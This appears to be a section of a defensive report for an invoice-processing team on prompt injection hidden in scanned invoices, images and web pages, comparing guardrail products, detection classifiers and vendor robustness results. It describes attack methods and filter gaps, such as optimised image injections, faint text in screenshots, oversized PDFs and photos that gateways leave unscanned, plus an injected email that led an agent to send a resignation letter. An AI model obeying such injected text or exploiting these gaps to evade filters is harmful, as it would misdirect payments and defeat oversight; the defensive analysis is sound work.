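Removing the injection from the OCR text was less effective than leaving it there with warnings around it. All three OCR defences still send the original image, so filtering the text leaves the injection in the image. Adding a warning to the filtered text helped on every model, which suggests that much of the protection came from the warnings.

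Chen and colleagues did not report how these defences affected legitimate tasks. The invoice team would need to check that before using compression or resizing, since suppliers often print bank details in small type.

### Why images can be weaker and still dangerous

The two papers test different things, so their results don't conflict. Zhang and colleagues compared the same words in two forms and found that an instruction loses force when it arrives as an image. Chen and colleagues showed how far an attacker can get by searching for words that work in an image, and they often made leading commercial models obey those images.

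In one of the Pictionary experiments, attacks optimised as text succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 92.9% of DirectInject cases. The same attacks drawn as images succeeded in 14.3%. When the researchers optimised new attacks for images, the rate rose to 56.1%, which is far too high for a payment system.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Plain written instructions were much less effective than their own attack, which dictates how the model's answer begins and so may work even if the model doesn't treat the image as a source of instructions.

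Their attacker could also choose where the text appeared and how large it was, and both choices strongly affected its success on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Pictionary removes both advantages by drawing all text in the same plain style, so the attacker controls only the words.

The studies also differed in how much they searched for attacks. Chen and colleagues ran their automated search directly against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In the Pictionary study, only the human testers attacked those two models directly, and the automated attacks were developed on other models and then replayed. The 16.7% for GPT-5.5 may therefore underestimate what a persistent automated attacker could achieve.

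The difference between text and images also affects whether the invoice team should give the model OCR text from scans. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested six models on matched text and image versions of 191 documents. Qwen carried out commands in OCR transcripts far more often than commands in the page images. Chen and colleagues got good results from adding OCR text, but only with warnings around it and against attacks that had not been adapted to the defense.

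The team could instead run OCR on the scan, check the result, redraw it in a plain style and send the model the new picture. This would remove computed pixel changes and the attacker's control over layout. However, a printed instruction would survive, and both the OCR software and the model could misread a digit. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this combination, so the team would have to test it on its own invoices.

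## Scanning images and documents with a filter

In April 2026, a Hacker News user wrote that most tools for detecting prompt injection scan only text. The accounts-payable team needs to know whether that is true, because cleaning or converting a file doesn't reliably stop an instruction that is printed in plain view or already part of a picture.

### Coverage of seven products

The first table shows what each product can scan for injections. "Not stated" means the vendor doesn't specify this in its instructions for the feature.

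| Product | Documents | Standalone images | Images inside documents | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | Text in PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel, CSV and TXT files | JPEG, PNG, BMP | No | No |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Not stated | JPEG, PNG | Not stated | Not stated |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Extracted text | No | No | No |
| Lakera Guard (now Check Point AI Guardrails) | Extracted text | Not yet | No | Early access |
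| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Not stated | Yes, if the company writes its own injection check | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | Extracted text | No | No | No |
| Enkrypt AI | Not stated | Yes, together with text | Not stated | Has an audio service, injection coverage not stated |

| Product | Size and region limits | Release status | Published accuracy on injected images | Date of information |
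|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 4 MB, one image per request, images only in the US and EU multi-regions | Images in preview since June 2026 | None found | October 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 4 MB, 20 images per request, first 100 words of each, injection check in four regions | Generally available since March 2025 | None found | March 2025 and undated |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters across up to five documents, selected regions | Available | Not applicable | December 2025 |
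| Lakera Guard | Not stated | Text available, images "coming soon" | Not applicable | Undated |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Whatever the judging model accepts | Open-source toolkit | None found | December 2025 |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens at a time | Open weights | Not applicable | April 2025 |
| Enkrypt AI | Not stated | Available | None found | Undated |

The Hacker News post was therefore right about most of these products. In April 2026, Bedrock had a ready-made detector for injections in images, and Enkrypt may have had one too. Google has since added image screening to Model Armor, but none of the seven vendors documents a check on pictures inside a PDF or Word file. The invoice team can work around this by converting every page to an image and submitting each image to the filter separately. The images should have the same resolution as those the model will receive, since resizing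 can change what a picture shows.

A vendor may also advertise image support that isn't designed to detect injection. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* describes a check for unsafe content, and Microsoft offers an image service that looks for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. An injected instruction, such as a line on an invoice asking for payment to a new account, may contain none of these.

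### Google Model Armor

Google publishes the most detailed list of limits. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the service does not screen audio, video, images embedded in files, or content encoded in Base64 or a similar notation. It also does not screen an image sent with text in the same request.

Several of these gaps can affect an ordinary invoice. A phone's scanning app may produce a PDF that contains only an image, so Model Armor has no text to check. If the invoice is a photo attached to an email, the company has to submit the text and the image separately, and the filter cannot assess them together. That matters because the most successful attack on the OpenClaw agent combined a message with an image. Model Armor would also be unable to check the text if the company applied Microsoft's version of spotlighting, which encodes documents in Base64, before the scan instead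 of after it.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* date the preview of image screening to 25 June 2026 and list no general release up to 21 October. If a customer sends an image to a region that doesn't support the feature, one field of the response reads "FAILURE". Software that only looks for a reported match could mistake that response for a clean result.

Size creates a similar problem, because Model Armor has skipped any file or text over 4 MB since September 2025. An attacker can easily make a PDF that large by adding a high-resolution picture, so the company should hold every skipped file. Long text is less of a concern than it was, because the injection filter's limit rose from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 10,000 that July and 65,536 (about 262,000 characters) in August 2026.

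Google describes image screening as a check for embedded threats, sensitive data and policy violations. That description is broad, so the team should submit a few test images containing harmless injected instructions and check that the injection filter responds to them.

Customers can set the injection filter to react at high confidence only, at medium and above, or at low and above. Google describes the risk of false positives at these settings as very low, moderate and high, respectively, but gives no percentages. It suggests starting at medium for most applications. Customers can also log detections without blocking anything, and a month of logging would give the invoice company a false positive rate for its own suppliers.

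Such a measurement will eventually go out of date because Google changes the filters. Google plans to retire the two oldest versions on 17 December 2026, with some regional exceptions, and customers who chose the "Stable" setting move to new versions automatically. An update in October 2026 improved injection detection for emails, documents and files from Google Workspace, the company's office suite. Google also offers exclusion rules, still in preview, which let customers exempt phrases that cause false alarms. The invoice company might want to exempt "please disregard our previous invoice", but it should keep the rule narrow because an attacker can write the same phrase.

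### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon has offered an image filter for prompt attacks since at least 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) lists prompt attacks among the filter's categories and advertises that it blocks "up to 88% of harmful multi modal content". That figure is for harmful content, such as hate or violence, and the announcement gives no detection rate for prompt injection.

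AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* lists only four regions where the prompt-attack check works on images: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. In eight others, including Ireland and London, the image filter is in preview and covers only hate, insults, sexual content and violence. A British company could therefore turn on image filtering in the London region and still have no protection against injection in images.

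For images that contain text, the filter evaluates only the first 100 words. Even a one-page invoice can exceed that, so the filter might miss an instruction at the bottom of the page. Moving the text down the page weakened the Repeat-After-Me attack, but the attack still often worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The invoice company could cut each page into overlapping strips of fewer than 100 words and submit up to 20 in one request. It would need to test whether the filter still recognises an instruction split between strips.

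Developers can easily leave images unchecked for prompt injection by mistake. Bedrock filters only text by default, and customers have to enable image filtering explicitly. AWS's sample code enables it for hate, insults, sexual content and violence but applies the prompt-attack filter only to text, so a developer who copied it would have an image filter that does not check for injections.

The other mistake is omitting tags. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a developer who calls a model through the InvokeModel function must tag the user's input so that the filter can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. Without tags, the filter does not check for prompt attacks. AWS also defines prompt attacks as user prompts that try to override the developer's instructions. In the invoice assistant, the user is an honest clerk and the attacker is a third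 party, so the team should tag the supplier's content for checking and find out whether the filter recognises attacks from third parties.

### The other five products

One part of Microsoft's Prompt Shields is designed to detect attacks in third-party documents, including fraud. Customers can apply it to tool results as well as user input, which suits an assistant that fetches emails through a mailbox tool. However, they have to extract the text from scans themselves and split anything longer than 10,000 characters. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources if the filter raises too many false alarms, but the invoice team should not exempt regular suppliers, because an attacker may have broken into a supplier's mailbox.

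According to Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security*, the product formerly called Lakera Guard screens text in more than 100 languages, and customers can ask to join an early test of image screening. *Lakera Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's developer documentation, includes no benchmark results for the product.

NVIDIA's *Multimodal Data with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to use a vision-language model to judge whether an image is safe. Its example checks a picture of a handgun. A company could replace that check with one for prompt injections, but it would have to write the new check and measure how well it works.

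Enkrypt AI's image service comes closest to what the invoice team needs. *Detect Image* describes a service that accepts an image together with text and has a separate injection detector, so the team could submit a page along with its covering email. Enkrypt gives no accuracy figure. Its sample response marks injection as 0 or 1 without a confidence score, so the customer would be unable to balance missed attacks against false alarms. Enkrypt's *Guardrail Detect Audio* describes a similar service for sound.

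Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small text classifier that a company can run on its own computers. It can check text in an image only after OCR software has extracted it.

### Coverage lost in integrations and gateways

A company can call a filter directly or switch it on inside another service that already handles its model traffic. The second option is easier, but the filter often scans less.

Model Armor's API accepts text, documents and images. Google Cloud lists six integrations with other services, and five of them, including the one with Google's platform for building agents, scan only text. The sixth, with Google's workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise, also scans documents but skips the images in them. A company that wants to scan all three types has to call the API directly and write the software that blocks flagged files, because the API only reports what it finds.

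Gateways, which pass an application's requests to models from different providers, can also leave gaps. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* describes how this popular gateway treats different kinds of content when a customer turns on scanning for both requests and tool results.

| Content | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| Text | Scans it |
| PDF, Office, CSV or text file included in the request | Scans it (since version 1.92.0) |
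| Document over 4 MB, or a link to a file stored elsewhere | Blocks the request |
| Image in the request | Lets it through unscanned |
| Image, audio or embedded file in a tool result | Lets it through unscanned |

LiteLLM blocks documents that it cannot scan, but an attacker can get around this by sending the invoice as a photo. LiteLLM does not scan the photo, whether it arrives in the request or through the assistant's mailbox tool. Customers can also turn off the blocking, and somebody annoyed by rejected invoices might do so without realising what this exposes. LiteLLM has a logging-only mode for trying out the filter, but that mode skips documents, so customers cannot use it to check for false alarms on PDF invoices.

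Other gateways behave differently with the same filter. Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* describes a switch for screening images, which customers should turn on only for the US and EU multi-regions. Text can also go unscanned. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* records a September 2026 fix for filters that had failed to extract the prompt from some requests in OpenAI's format. The invoice team should send a test image through the complete system and look for it in the filter's own log, because the assistant can answer normally even when the filter received nothing.

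### OCR followed by a text classifier

The simplest way to scan a picture is to extract its words with OCR and pass them to a text classifier. The invoice company already runs OCR to compare each PDF with its visible page, so it can easily add a text filter. A text-only product can therefore be useful for scans and photos too.

The method fails when OCR cannot read the text, as with InkJect's skewed letters, or when the image contains no text. The classifier can also fail on words that OCR reads perfectly, as PromptGuard did with most injected PDFs and Microsoft's filter did with the EchoLeak email.

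High scores on public tests may not carry over to new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten text filters on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's score fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some filters had encountered the public prompts in training. The study covered harmful requests in general, and only in text, so the figures don't apply directly to invoices, but they are a good reason to test a filter with attacks that its developer has never published.

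### Classifiers trained on pictures

An image classifier works on the picture directly and needs no OCR. Its main weakness is that it may learn differences unrelated to the attacks. If the attacks in its training data came from online shops and the harmless examples from news sites, it could score well by recognising shop images instead of detecting attacks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, addressed this by training on pairs of web pages that were identical except for the injection. Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 contain injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. Let *x*⁺ be the page with the injection, *x*⁻ the same page without it, and *f* the classifier's score. Training minimises

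½[BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty for putting a page in the wrong class. The last term is a penalty that shrinks as the injected page's score rises above that of its harmless twin. Here *m* is the target margin between the two scores, and λ is the weight on this term. Since the two pages share a topic and layout, the classifier can reduce this penalty only by responding to the injection.

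The resulting screenshot classifier had a false positive rate of 6.08% and an F1 score of 93.32. F1 combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Half the test pages contained an attack, so these figures imply that the classifier caught about 93% of attacks. Injections were harder to detect in screenshots than in text, even with a classifier built for the purpose. The text version caught about 98% of attacks in the HTML of the same pages, with a false positive rate of 1.35%.

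These are the best available figures for detecting realistic injections in screenshots, but they probably overstate how well the classifier would do elsewhere. The researchers trained and tested it on the same collection. To enter that collection, a page from a real website had to trigger an existing classifier or match a list of suspicious phrases, and then get at least four of six votes from three language models. The test therefore omits attacks that all of these methods missed. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the injection appeared in both the screenshot and the page's text, so the results are little guide to how well the classifier detects near-invisible writing. It may also do worse on documents such as invoices, which look very different from web pages.

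### Vision-language models as judges

A company can instead ask a vision-language model whether a file contains an injection. The model needs no special training and can explain its verdict, but it can raise many false alarms. Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked general models to judge the HTML of their test pages. The table's detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates, and its last column applies the false positive rates to the 4,000 invoices the company receives each month.

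| Judge | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | Equivalent false alarms per 4,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 1,013 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% | 908 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 840 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 2,677 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 573 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% | 161 |

Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, so these judges might raise fewer false alarms on invoices. On the web pages, Haiku caught nearly every attack because it flagged pages so readily, including two-thirds of the harmless ones. Opus missed about one attack in five but rarely flagged a harmless page.

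The judge may also refuse to analyse a file. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge between 25% and 30% of the pages. Holding every refused file is the safe policy, but it means holding more harmless files. On HTML, counting refusals as alarms raised the false positive rate from 6.5% to 23.6%. The company should choose a judge that rarely refuses.

Li and Li (2026) report much better results on images in *MPIDetector*. They gave each judge four worked examples and asked it to label each image benign, suspicious or malicious, counting "suspicious" as an alarm. The best model classified 99.28% of images correctly, and none of the judges raised a false alarm. But the harmless images were 1,000 photos of yoga poses and only 72 harder cases. A judge could tell a yoga photo from a malicious web page without recognizing an injection, so these results are very weak evidence of how well the judges would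 do on invoices.

Li and Li also detected up to 99.80% of 500 web pages with adversarial perturbations. They instructed the judge to look for greenish noise and unnatural grain, because real websites tend to have flat, clean colours. Those instructions would be a poor choice for the invoice company, since a phone photo of a crumpled invoice has plenty of grain and odd colours.

A judge also has to account for the assistant's task. The sentence "open the reviews tab" may be harmless for one user request and a diversion from another. To test this, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, built 9,954 pairs of user requests and web screenshots. They added text to real pages and asked six models whether the text would divert an agent from the request and where on the page the text was. The first column below is the ratio of two of their published rates.

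| Judge | Attacks caught | Caught attacks located correctly | Caught attacks still flagged after harmless text replaced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 72% | 88.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64% | 2.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 78.8% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 94.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 40% | 11.7% | 34.5% |

Gemma-3-27B caught more attacks than most of the others but almost never identified the right text. When Lee and Choi replaced the attack with a sentence that fitted the user's request, in the same place and style, it still reported an attack 77% of the time, so its correct detections evidently depended little on the injected words. A clerk who relied on its highlighting would check the wrong part of the invoice, find no problem there and perhaps release it.

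Lee and Choi offer a partial remedy called ReadGate. The software draws the judge's box on the page, asks the same model to transcribe the text inside, and searches for a better location if the transcription does not match the text the judge quoted. ReadGate raised Llama-4-Scout's rate of correct locations from 3.8% to 32.7%, by a stricter standard than the one in the table. It cannot detect attacks that the judge missed.

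Comparing a document's text with the user's request creates a problem specific to invoices. If a clerk asks the assistant to pay a bill, an injected instruction to pay it into another account appears to fit the request. A filter that flags only departures from the task may therefore approve the attack that would cost the company most.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious files are rare, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company processes 20,000 files a day, ten of them malicious, and its filter detects 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. The filter will catch nine malicious files and flag about 200 harmless ones (1% of 19,990).

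If π is the share of files that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

In this example, 4.3% of alarms are real attacks, or about one in 23. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 4.8%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 31%, with the same nine catches and about 20 false alarms. A buyer with this many files should therefore ask about false positives first. At the screenshot classifier's false positive rate of 6.08%, the company would have about 1,215 false alarms a day.

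BrowseSafe++ reports evidence of this in practice. The deployed browser agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages in a little over a year. After removing duplicates, the researchers found 58,036 pages with an injection, including some that only the phrase list had caught. At most about 11% of the classifier's alarms were among them. An agent's developer may accept that rate in a first check that feeds a more careful one, but a clerk could not review the flagged pages by hand.

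Scanning each page of a file separately makes a false alarm more likely for the file as a whole. With a 1% false positive rate per image and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-page document is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Cutting pages into strips to stay under Bedrock's 100-word limit would have the same effect.

A company can reduce the workload by sending flagged files to a slower check. If that check confirmed 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms, staff at the large company would review about 18 files a day, of which eight would be malicious. The overall detection rate would fall to 81%. These figures also depend on the second check working as well on files the first one flagged as it does on other files. It may not, since both checks may well mistake an honest supplier's note to "ignore the bank details on our last invoice" for an attack.

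The invoice company is small enough to tolerate a less accurate filter. At a false positive rate of 6.08%, the filter would hold about 243 harmless invoices a month, or 11 per working day. If each took three minutes to review, the work would take about 12 hours a month. The greater danger is that clerks who have released hundreds of harmless invoices will stop looking carefully.

### Choosing and placing a filter for invoices

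A limited search found no independent test of any of the seven products on images containing injections. Bedrock, Model Armor and Enkrypt can scan images, but without such a test none of them meets the definition of production-grade for this purpose. None of the detection rates above were measured against an attacker who keeps revising an image until the filter passes it.

The invoice team should therefore start with a text filter, because there are more products to choose from. It can send the email body and the visible text of the attached pages in one request, so that the filter can detect an instruction split between them. An image filter is worth adding as a second check, mainly for writing that OCR misses, if it is available in the company's region and the team has measured its false alarms on real invoices.

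The software should hold an invoice if either filter flags it, skips it, refuses it or returns an error. It should not tell the sender why, since an attacker could use that feedback. These holds will sometimes delay payments to regular suppliers by a day.

No filter can verify a politely worded notice of new bank details, so the company still has to check the account against its own supplier records.

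## Comparing how well models and screen-reading agents resist injection

An injected instruction that gets through cleaning and filtering reaches the model, which may still ignore it. Developers test how well their models resist such instructions and publish the results in system cards, the safety and security reports that accompany new models. The accounts-payable team can use these results to choose a model, but they depend heavily on how the developer ran each test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.07% of attack attempts succeeded in one test and 57% in another.

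### What the developers publish

The table compares Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 with figures for one Google model and one OpenAI model. Extra safeguards are checks that a developer adds on top of the model's own resistance. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Model and test | Source of the attacks | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
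| Fable 5.1, mixed agent tasks | Human competitors attacking other models | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts | – |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, operating a screen | Automated attacker optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
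| Fable 5.1, browsing | Attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios within 10 attempts | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mixed agent tasks | Human competitors attacking other models | – | 9.2% after 15 attempts | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | OpenAI's own tests | 3.77% | – | – |

Anthropic does not report results for images separately in any of these tests. In the browser test, some attacks appeared in screenshots and others in the page's text, and Anthropic combined the results. The screen test comes closest to measuring images, because the agent works through a graphical interface. Its 0.07% result is encouraging but may not apply to scanned invoices, which look very different from a desktop.

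Gray Swan, a security company, runs the mixed-task test, which it created with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. It collected attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked across many models. The test's 37 scenarios involve serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment, so they are relevant to the invoice company. For most models from developers other than Anthropic, the attack success rate was between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to injection, while the other models may have had some.

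TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from OpenAI's August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. Attacks typed by the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in content that the model read through a tool succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The rate for hidden instructions is the one that matters to the invoice company, and on Sol it is about 75 times the rate for typed attacks.

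All of these models have successors. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model's system card has a section on injection, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the topics of a review. A company considering Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 should look for that model's own results, since they may differ from its predecessor's.

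Developers also revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed the alignment section six days later. The team should save a copy of the card it relied on.

### Rates with different numbers of attempts

Suppose one developer reports that 2% of attempts succeed, and another reports that attackers succeed in 20% of tasks within 50 attempts. If each attempt is independent, a 2% success rate per attempt becomes about 64% over 50 attempts, so the second model is safer even though its reported figure is ten times higher.

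The assumption that attempts are independent also needs checking. In Anthropic's browser test, a success rate of 2.64% per attempt would become 23% over ten independent attempts, but attackers succeeded in 9% of the scenarios because their successes were concentrated in a few of them. In the screen test, all five successful attempts against Claude Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios.

Suppose scenario *i* has its own chance *pᵢ* of falling to each attempt. The expected share of *N* scenarios that fall within *k* attempts is

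(1/*N*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ]

If an attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over all scenarios, is never higher than 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ᵏ, where *p̄* is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. This limit can be far above the true chance when a few scenarios are easy and the rest are nearly impossible.

VentureBeat reports that a single attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

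An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the Repeat-After-Me tests, repeated revision made attacks more successful. Many attempts are therefore a demanding test only if the attacker makes useful changes between them.

With safeguards on, no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a company will face, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.7%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks, (1 − 0.027)¹¹⁰. The scenarios are not a random sample, so that limit is uncertain.

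### The ranking changes with the task

The next table compares the share of injection attempts that succeeded against four Claude models. All four used extended thinking, which means they reasoned at length before answering, and none had extra safeguards.

| Model | Coding, earlier attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Operating a screen | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
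| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

Sonnet 5 resisted injection best in coding and browsing, but did much worse than Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 when operating a screen. A single overall score would hide this difference. Some of the gaps are too small to support a ranking. For example, attackers succeeded in two of the 110 browser scenarios against Sonnet 5 and seven against Opus 5, a difference that could be chance.

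Most of the responses behind Fable 5.1's coding figures came from Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in its place when a classifier suspects misuse in cybersecurity or biology. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response in the test with the earlier attacker, and about 64% in the test with the stronger attacker. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack occurred on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

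Fable 5.1 may therefore be far more resistant than the 57% figure implies. But it answered only requests that had not triggered the classifier, and these may have contained attacks that were easier to resist. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded at about the same rate whichever model answered.

Legitimate invoices rarely contain material about hacking or biology, so they should seldom trigger this replacement, but an attacker could add such material on purpose. A company using a model with this feature should record which model answered each request and hold any invoice that an unexpected model processed.

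Turning thinking off raised attackers' success rate against Opus 5 in the screen test from 0.18% to 3.57%. A team that did this to save money could lose much of the protection it had chosen the model for. Anthropic also says that Gray Swan mislabelled some earlier runs of Claude 5 models as "without thinking" when the models had used it. Older cards may therefore overstate how safe those models were without thinking.

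A benchmark can change while keeping its name. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8% for the same model, in results that include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The team should compare models within one edition of a benchmark, and preferably within one card.

### How training produces resistance

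To train a model to resist injection, developers usually give it practice tasks in which an email, page or file contains an injected instruction, and reward it for finishing the user's task without following that instruction. Google says training on adversarial data significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance to indirect injection.

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system instructions take priority over the user's request, and both take priority over anything a tool returns. This works only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from, so the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured can undermine it.

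Resistance to injection also depends on how the company's code passes attachments to the model. The team can test the same file both as part of the clerk's message and as a tool result before choosing between the two methods.

Human testers can't write enough attacks to cover every wording, so developers train models to write them. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. In one of its attacks, a malicious email made the browser agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used such attacks to train the agent further.

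TechRepublic reports that OpenAI later trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. As the attacker improves, the defender gets harder practice. A model can become very good at resisting the attacker it trained against, so its success rate against that attacker is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar methods.

Gray Swan's tests of Claude show how much the measured success rate can depend on the attacker. Its automated attacker, Shade, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. The earlier version succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer, on a more varied set of attacks, and the rate rose to 90.93%. Anthropic had counted injection robustness among Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8.

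These results support Ye and colleagues' argument that models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar wording. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker less constrained than a realistic one, because it had practised on the exact test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. That is fair for a one-off target, but the invoice assistant does a predictable job, so an attacker can build an imitation of it to practise on.

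The coding test with the earlier attacker was in one respect easier for the newest models, because Gray Swan trained that attacker against older Claude models and ran it unchanged against the latest ones. An attacker with an Anthropic account could develop attacks directly against the current model.

### Safeguards inside browser and desktop agents

Anthropic's auto mode combines two kinds of check on its agents. Prompt injection probes inspect what a tool returns and flag content that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A second classifier inspects the model's proposed tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. An attacker has to get past both checks.

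The probes greatly reduced the number of successful attack attempts in coding scenarios but protected few scenarios completely. With the stronger attacker, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. The per-scenario result matters more if an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

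In screen-based tasks, the probes did not change the attack success rates of Fable 5.1 (0.07%) or Opus 5 (0.18%). Those rates were already so low that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. With thinking off, Opus 5 had more room to improve, but its rate fell only from 3.57% to 3.29%. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 4.86% to 1.04%. The benefit of the probes therefore varies between models, and a good result on text-heavy coding tasks may not carry over to screen-based ones.

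Auto mode did best in the browser. Attackers succeeded at least once in seven of the 110 scenarios on Opus 5 without safeguards, and in none with auto mode. The Decoder had earlier reported an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The newer results show how much such a figure can depend on the software around the model. The attackers in the newer tests had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not revise them to evade auto mode.

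In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic used a "Best-of-N" attacker, which tries and combines many known techniques. It tested each model without safeguards, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones. This comparison is useful to buyers because it separates the model's resistance from the product's.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs the probes, so the browser figures without safeguards do not apply to it, though they may well apply to an agent that a company builds itself. The invoice team should plan with the figures for the model alone unless Anthropic confirms that the probes inspect its company's API traffic.

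Google uses classifiers to inspect emails and files for Gemini in its workplace apps. If they find malicious instructions, Gemini either drops the unsafe content or blocks the whole response. Google also surrounds the content with reminders to keep to the user's task, removes suspicious links and doesn't display images from outside addresses. That last measure blocks the method EchoLeak used to send data out of Copilot. Google's post doesn't include success rates for the combined defenses.

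Google described further checks for its Chrome agent in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025). A classifier scans the page for injections while the agent plans. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the untrusted page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. This design would suit the invoice assistant, although a payment to the wrong account can look consistent with a request to pay a bill.

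### Brave's faint text in screenshots

Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's browser Comet in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025). Comet let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. Brave's researchers wrote barely noticeable instructions on a page, in faint blue letters on a yellow background. Comet extracted the words, probably by OCR, and passed them to its model, which followed them using the browser's tools.

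If OCR was responsible, it also removed the usual difficulty of getting a model to read faint text, because the model received the pale letters as ordinary text. The invoice team could create this problem by adding OCR to help the model read scans.

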